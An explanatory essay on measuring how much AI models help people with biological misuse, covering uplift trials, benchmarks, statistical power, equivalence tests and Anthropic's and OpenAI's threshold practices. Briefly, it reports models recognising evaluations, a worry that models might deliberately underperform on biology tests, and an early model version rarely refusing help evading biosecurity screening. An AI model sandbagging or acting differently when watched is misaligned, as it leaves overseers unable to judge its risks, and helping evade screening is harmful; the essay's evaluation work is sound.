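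The participants may also differ from attackers in ways that matter. Active Site paid by the hour, and critics of novice trials suggest adding a large bonus for finishing, since a determined attacker would try harder. They also object that participants could read online forums but not post questions or email an expert. These restrictions applied to both groups, so they don't bias the comparison in an obvious direction, but they make both conditions less realistic. A trial could give AI to only one group and let both use every other resource. That would measure what AI adds for someone who can also ask people for help, which could be less if a stranger on a forum can give the same help as the model.

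### What a quick test can catch

A model-alone test can finish before a company releases the model. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with the separate filtering system switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. An eight-week trial would have finished too late to prompt that change before release.

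Quick tests are also easy to repeat, although they aren't always cheap to create. Righetti puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models often beat the experts within months, which makes the benchmark much less useful for ruling out danger.

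Until recently, Righetti writes, companies could treat a model's below-expert score on biology benchmarks as evidence of low risk. Project Fetch shows why that evidence was never very strong, since Opus 4.1 couldn't program a robot dog alone, but a team using it was twice as fast as a team without it. A poor score for the model alone is weak evidence about uplift unless the assessor knows where the model failed and whether the likely user could have helped.

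A high score by a model working alone is an early warning, because the skill of an attacker with the same tools may no longer matter, as apparently happened in RAND's cyber challenges. The score is a less clear warning for laboratory work, which still needs skilled people or a robotic laboratory.

This evidence is weaker when models recognise that they are being tested. Among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor, and worries that models might deliberately do badly on biology tests. Vaccaro and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of current benchmarks. A model could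 also suspect a test in trials with people, but weeks of messages from confused beginners may look less like a test than a set of expert questions does.

### Novices or experts

Most laboratory studies of uplift have used novices because there are so many of them. A crude calculation shows why their number could matter. If one American in a million would try to kill millions of people given the means, there are about 300 such people in the country. If 200,000 Americans have biology doctorates and are just as likely to want this, we would expect only 0.2 of the 300 to be among them. AI would have to help each expert 1,500 times as much as each novice for the two groups to contribute equally to the added risk.

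That calculation also makes it less reassuring when a trial finds no clear benefit from AI for novices. A gain of 0.01 percentage points for the novices would match a gain of 15 points for the experts. Active Site's trial couldn't reliably detect even a doubling from 6.6%, and no trial of realistic size could detect a gain of 0.01 points. If the reason to worry about novices is that there are so many of them, a trial can show that AI gives them a large advantage, but it can't rule out a small advantage that still matters.

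Critics of novice trials think that experts matter more and will benefit sooner. An expert knows which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model may help specialists past their obstacles long before it can take a beginner through a whole procedure. Waiting for novices to succeed would then give the warning too late. The critics also point to past attackers. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Two cases can't establish how common such people are, but they are a reason to doubt that intent to attack is equally rare in every group.

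Both sides can be right at different times. While novices gain almost nothing from AI, specialists may account for most of the added risk, even though there are many more novices. As models improve, a small gain for each novice could add more risk in total than a large gain for each specialist. An assessor who wants early warning should therefore test people with some training first.

Experts don't always benefit from AI, however. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were slower with it, especially on work they knew well. A virologist may likewise get little help with virology but a lot with an unfamiliar computing or production problem. Trials with experts should include tasks just outside the participants' specialty, because an expert working alone would need help with those.

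No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the lab. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run than Active Site's, because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to begin pilot studies now.

Experts also differ widely in ability, which makes two randomly assigned groups hard to compare when they are small. One solution is to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half of them using AI first. Each person then serves as their own comparison. If ρ is the correlation between one person's scores on the two tasks, this design needs about

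(1 − ρ) / 2

times as many people as a trial with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 experts would give about the same precision as 100. The saving depends on two conditions. The tasks must be about equally hard, and what an expert learns from AI on one task mustn't help with the next. If it does, experts who use AI first will do better when they later work without it, and the measured uplift will be too small.

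### Trials that vary who carries out the work

The risk sum requires the success rate for each kind of person with each kind of access, on the same task and with the same model. A matched trial measures these rates directly. In the invented example, it would give success rates of 1%, 2% and 20%, and assessors could recalculate the risk whenever the shares changed, without testing anyone again. The trial could also show whether the risk would rise as laboratory equipment became easier to connect to AI.

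Testing each kind of person with each kind of AI access is the best design for estimating risk, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Three kinds of people and three kinds of access make nine combinations, and adding a group without AI for each kind of person makes twelve. Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. Most of that was fixed cost, so a larger trial would cost less per person, but most assessors still couldn't afford a trial of a thousand people.

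Assessors can save money by leaving out combinations that could hardly change the result. In the invented example, an error of 5 points in the success rate with direct execution would change the estimate of R by 0.5 points. An error of only 0.5 points in the success rate with chat would change it by almost as much, 0.45 points, because nine times as many attackers use chat. The chat condition therefore needs far more participants than the direct-execution condition. Assessors can postpone testing combinations that few attackers could use, such as novices with their own robotic laboratory, until access spreads.

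Timing remains a problem. Righetti proposes running benchmarks on every release and a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. If misuse becomes a more constant concern, he suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out. One trial can also cover several models, and he says adding a model is simple. But measuring each model's effect separately would require more people, because participants who can switch between models produce one combined result.

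His schedule works only if companies can reverse their decisions. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows more uplift than expected, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the model. The trial has to come before the release if the model will be downloadable, or if a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

### How many people a trial needs

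Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a trial of dangerous capabilities should treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. They want researchers to name the smallest effect that would worry them, then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, instead of the 80% most trials aim for. The table applies this advice to a task like Active Site's, where 6.6% of people succeed without AI. It uses the formula given earlier for that trial.

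| Smallest worrying effect | Success rate with AI | People per group for an 80% chance of detection | People per group for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate doubles | 13.2% | about 250 | about 440 |
| Success rate rises by 15 points | 21.6% | about 63 | about 111 |
| Success rate rises fivefold | 33% | about 25 | about 44 |

The size of effect a trial is designed to detect matters more than whether it has an 80% or 95% chance of detecting it. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect of concern. Active Site's trial was more than large enough to detect that, but too small to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise of 15 points, which Righetti says would matter for policy. The method assumes that someone can say in advance how much uplift is too much, which is a judgement about acceptable risk rather than a statistical result. It also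 assumes a reasonable guess at the baseline, which Active Site's designers got wrong.

Most earlier trials fell far short of these numbers. The survey by Vaccaro and colleagues lists one by Anthropic with 8 people in each condition, another with 10, and one by OpenAI with 25. A trial with 8 people per group would miss even a very large effect of 1.2 standard deviations about a fifth of the time.

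*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead prioritizes avoiding false alarms. It recommends that researchers making a new claim about AI's effects allow only a 0.5% risk of a false alarm, because early mistakes could mislead a young field. With 440 people per group, this stricter test would miss a true doubling about 24% of the time, compared with 5% for the ordinary test. A trial would need about 720 people per group to keep the miss rate at 5% under the stricter test.

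The standard of evidence can depend on the purpose. Researchers can wait for very strong evidence before stating as fact that a model helps people do something dangerous, while a developer adds safeguards on weaker evidence. The guidelines recommend reporting the exact strength of the evidence and the size of the effect with its uncertainty, and labelling results as suggestive or strong instead of just significant or not. They also note that replications in the social sciences usually find effects less than half the size of the original ones, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on one striking trial.

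The same disagreement affects trials with several outcomes. Researchers who run many tests usually make each one stricter to avoid chance findings. Vaccaro and colleagues want these corrections to be lenient and ask for both corrected and uncorrected results. Active Site's result for cell culture among regular attenders (P = 0.025) is significant without correction. A standard correction for four tasks lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, so a reader who saw only the corrected result would miss a possible warning.

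### Showing that an effect is small

Because a small trial can miss a real effect, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for an equivalence test before anyone claims that a model is safe. In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming that AI makes no difference and look for evidence against this. In an equivalence test, they start by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, and have to show that it isn't. They decide beforehand how large an effect can be and still count as negligible, and can claim a negligible effect only if the data rule out effects beyond those limits. For misuse, only the upper limit matters, because the concern is that AI makes attackers more effective.

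The upper end of Active Site's confidence interval for U was 2.62, so the trial supports the claim that the models made novices less than five times as likely to succeed, but not that they made novices less than twice as likely. If researchers chose the limit after seeing the interval, they could pick 3 and announce that the models had passed. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to register the limit and the analysis in advance. A public plan for such a trial could help attackers, so they suggest that government AI institutes keep these plans in secure registers and review them.

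If AI truly made no difference, a trial would need about 310 people per group to have a 95% chance of passing the test at a limit of 2. It would also have to be run carefully, because many common faults make the two groups look alike. Members of the control group may secretly use AI, people given AI may ignore it, and participants may give up early. These faults make it easier to claim safety in an equivalence test, whereas in an ordinary trial they make it harder to claim an effect. Before relying on a passing result, assessors need to show that the people with AI used it competently and that the others didn't use it. Even then, the claim covers only the models, tasks and people in the trial.

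### Forecasting uplift from benchmarks

Since companies can't run a large trial for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would collect earlier models for which both are available and fit an equation of the form

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where each BM is a score on one benchmark and each β is the weight that best fits the earlier trials. They could then enter a new model's scores and get a forecast within hours. Companies would still run human trials as spot checks, and whenever the forecast passed a set limit. A forecast for biology might use tests of biological knowledge and of following instructions, while one for cyberattacks might use programming tests.

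As written, the equation predicts a U of 0 for a model that scores zero on every benchmark, which would mean that nobody with access to the model succeeds. Such a model should have a U of about 1, and adding a constant would fix this. The lack of data is a bigger problem. For one task, reconstructing a virus, the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues lists three values of U from Anthropic's trials: 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. With three benchmarks, the equation could almost always fit these values exactly, whatever the scores, so its predictions would be unreliable despite the perfect fit.

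The method also assumes that the link between scores and uplift will hold. The link could break when models reach the top of a benchmark, when developers train for it, or when people move from a chat window to a model that acts. Vaccaro and colleagues note that user training, tools, computing budgets and repeated practice can change uplift, but their equation includes none of these. They suggest using the method for minor new versions of a model, which is sensible because other factors are less likely to have changed. Researchers could test the method by publishing a forecast before each new trial.

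A forecast also applies only to the task in the trial, which will be a harmless proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues would calculate how similar two tasks are from characteristics such as their complexity, the knowledge they require and how long they take. They would trust a proxy only after it had predicted results on other, similar tasks. In their main proposal, the R² must be above 0.25, which means the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results. But in their worked-out version, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which means the proxy may explain only about 6%.

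In an invented example, they rate two biology tasks as 0.78 similar and calculate an 88% chance that one is a valid proxy for the other. With the same settings, two tasks with zero similarity would still have a 68% chance. They say the numbers are only an illustration and that real ones would have to come from data. Those data can't include the most dangerous tasks, so assessors would always have to assume that a pattern found among safe tasks also holds for the most dangerous ones.

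### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

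A trial with novices suits CB-1, because that threshold is about helping people with little training. CB-2 is about whether a model can replace an expert, which even a trial with experts doesn't measure directly. An assessor could test this by comparing teams that have the model but lack one specialist with teams that have the specialist but no model. If the teams with the model did as well, the model would have replaced the specialist, at least for the task in the trial.

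Anthropic's trials have come closer to this over time. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 biologists with doctoral-level training wrote plans for virology work. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, so U was about 1.7. But even the best plans weren't fully viable, and nobody tried to carry them out.

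To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave expert teams two open-ended research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants on the first problem and 14 of 16 on the second thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times as long as the teams had.

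These are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and a group working without it would have provided a measurement. The developers in METR's trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The graders' estimate could also rise because the reports became longer or more elaborate but no more useful. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at searching the literature and at computation, but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. A team of specialists in these viruses wrote the highest-rated report, which hints that the model hadn't replaced their knowledge, though one team is little evidence.

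Anthropic weighed the trial alongside other evidence, without a formula, and judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives another example of such a judgement. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2, so Anthropic placed it below the threshold too. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models.

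Comparing each model with the last can hide a large change made up of small ones. thezvi agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but fairly complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed it. Anthropic could announce before the next trial, for instance, that it will treat the model as CB-2 if independent graders give any team at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. It could still raise the classification for other reasons, but it would have to explain publicly any decision to ignore its own limit.

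OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological evaluations for each. The company classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. According to thezvi, the model's scores fell slightly on the High biology tests and rose slightly on the Critical ones.

Many of OpenAI's biology tests use the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in the life sciences, lists eight such tests, all question sets or prediction tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three newer ones. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have read the answers, but the sample is small. If a model called 14 of the 21 correctly,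 or 67%, the margin of error would run from about 43% to 85%, so it might have been guessing.

In a second evaluation, the model develops new methods for predicting biological results, and graders score the methods' accuracy and originality separately. The third, by Sequitur Research, has the model carry out a simulated laboratory workflow in which it modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms and designs checks on its own work. Of the three, this comes closest to the model doing laboratory work directly. OpenAI calls all three exploratory, and it would need to check them against real results before using one for a threshold decision.

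Waiting for a trial to prove that a model has crossed a threshold would leave little time to respond. Righetti notes that the filters companies now use to block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and that using safeguards early lets developers fix weaknesses and reduce false alarms. He separates when a company should start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. These questions call for different standards of evidence. A rising model-alone score or a rough forecast is enough to justify starting, because a mistake would mean some unnecessary engineering. A company that wants to remove safeguards, or release a model without them, should need a trial that covers the kinds of people and access that contribute most to the risk and is large enough to rule out the smallest worrying effect.
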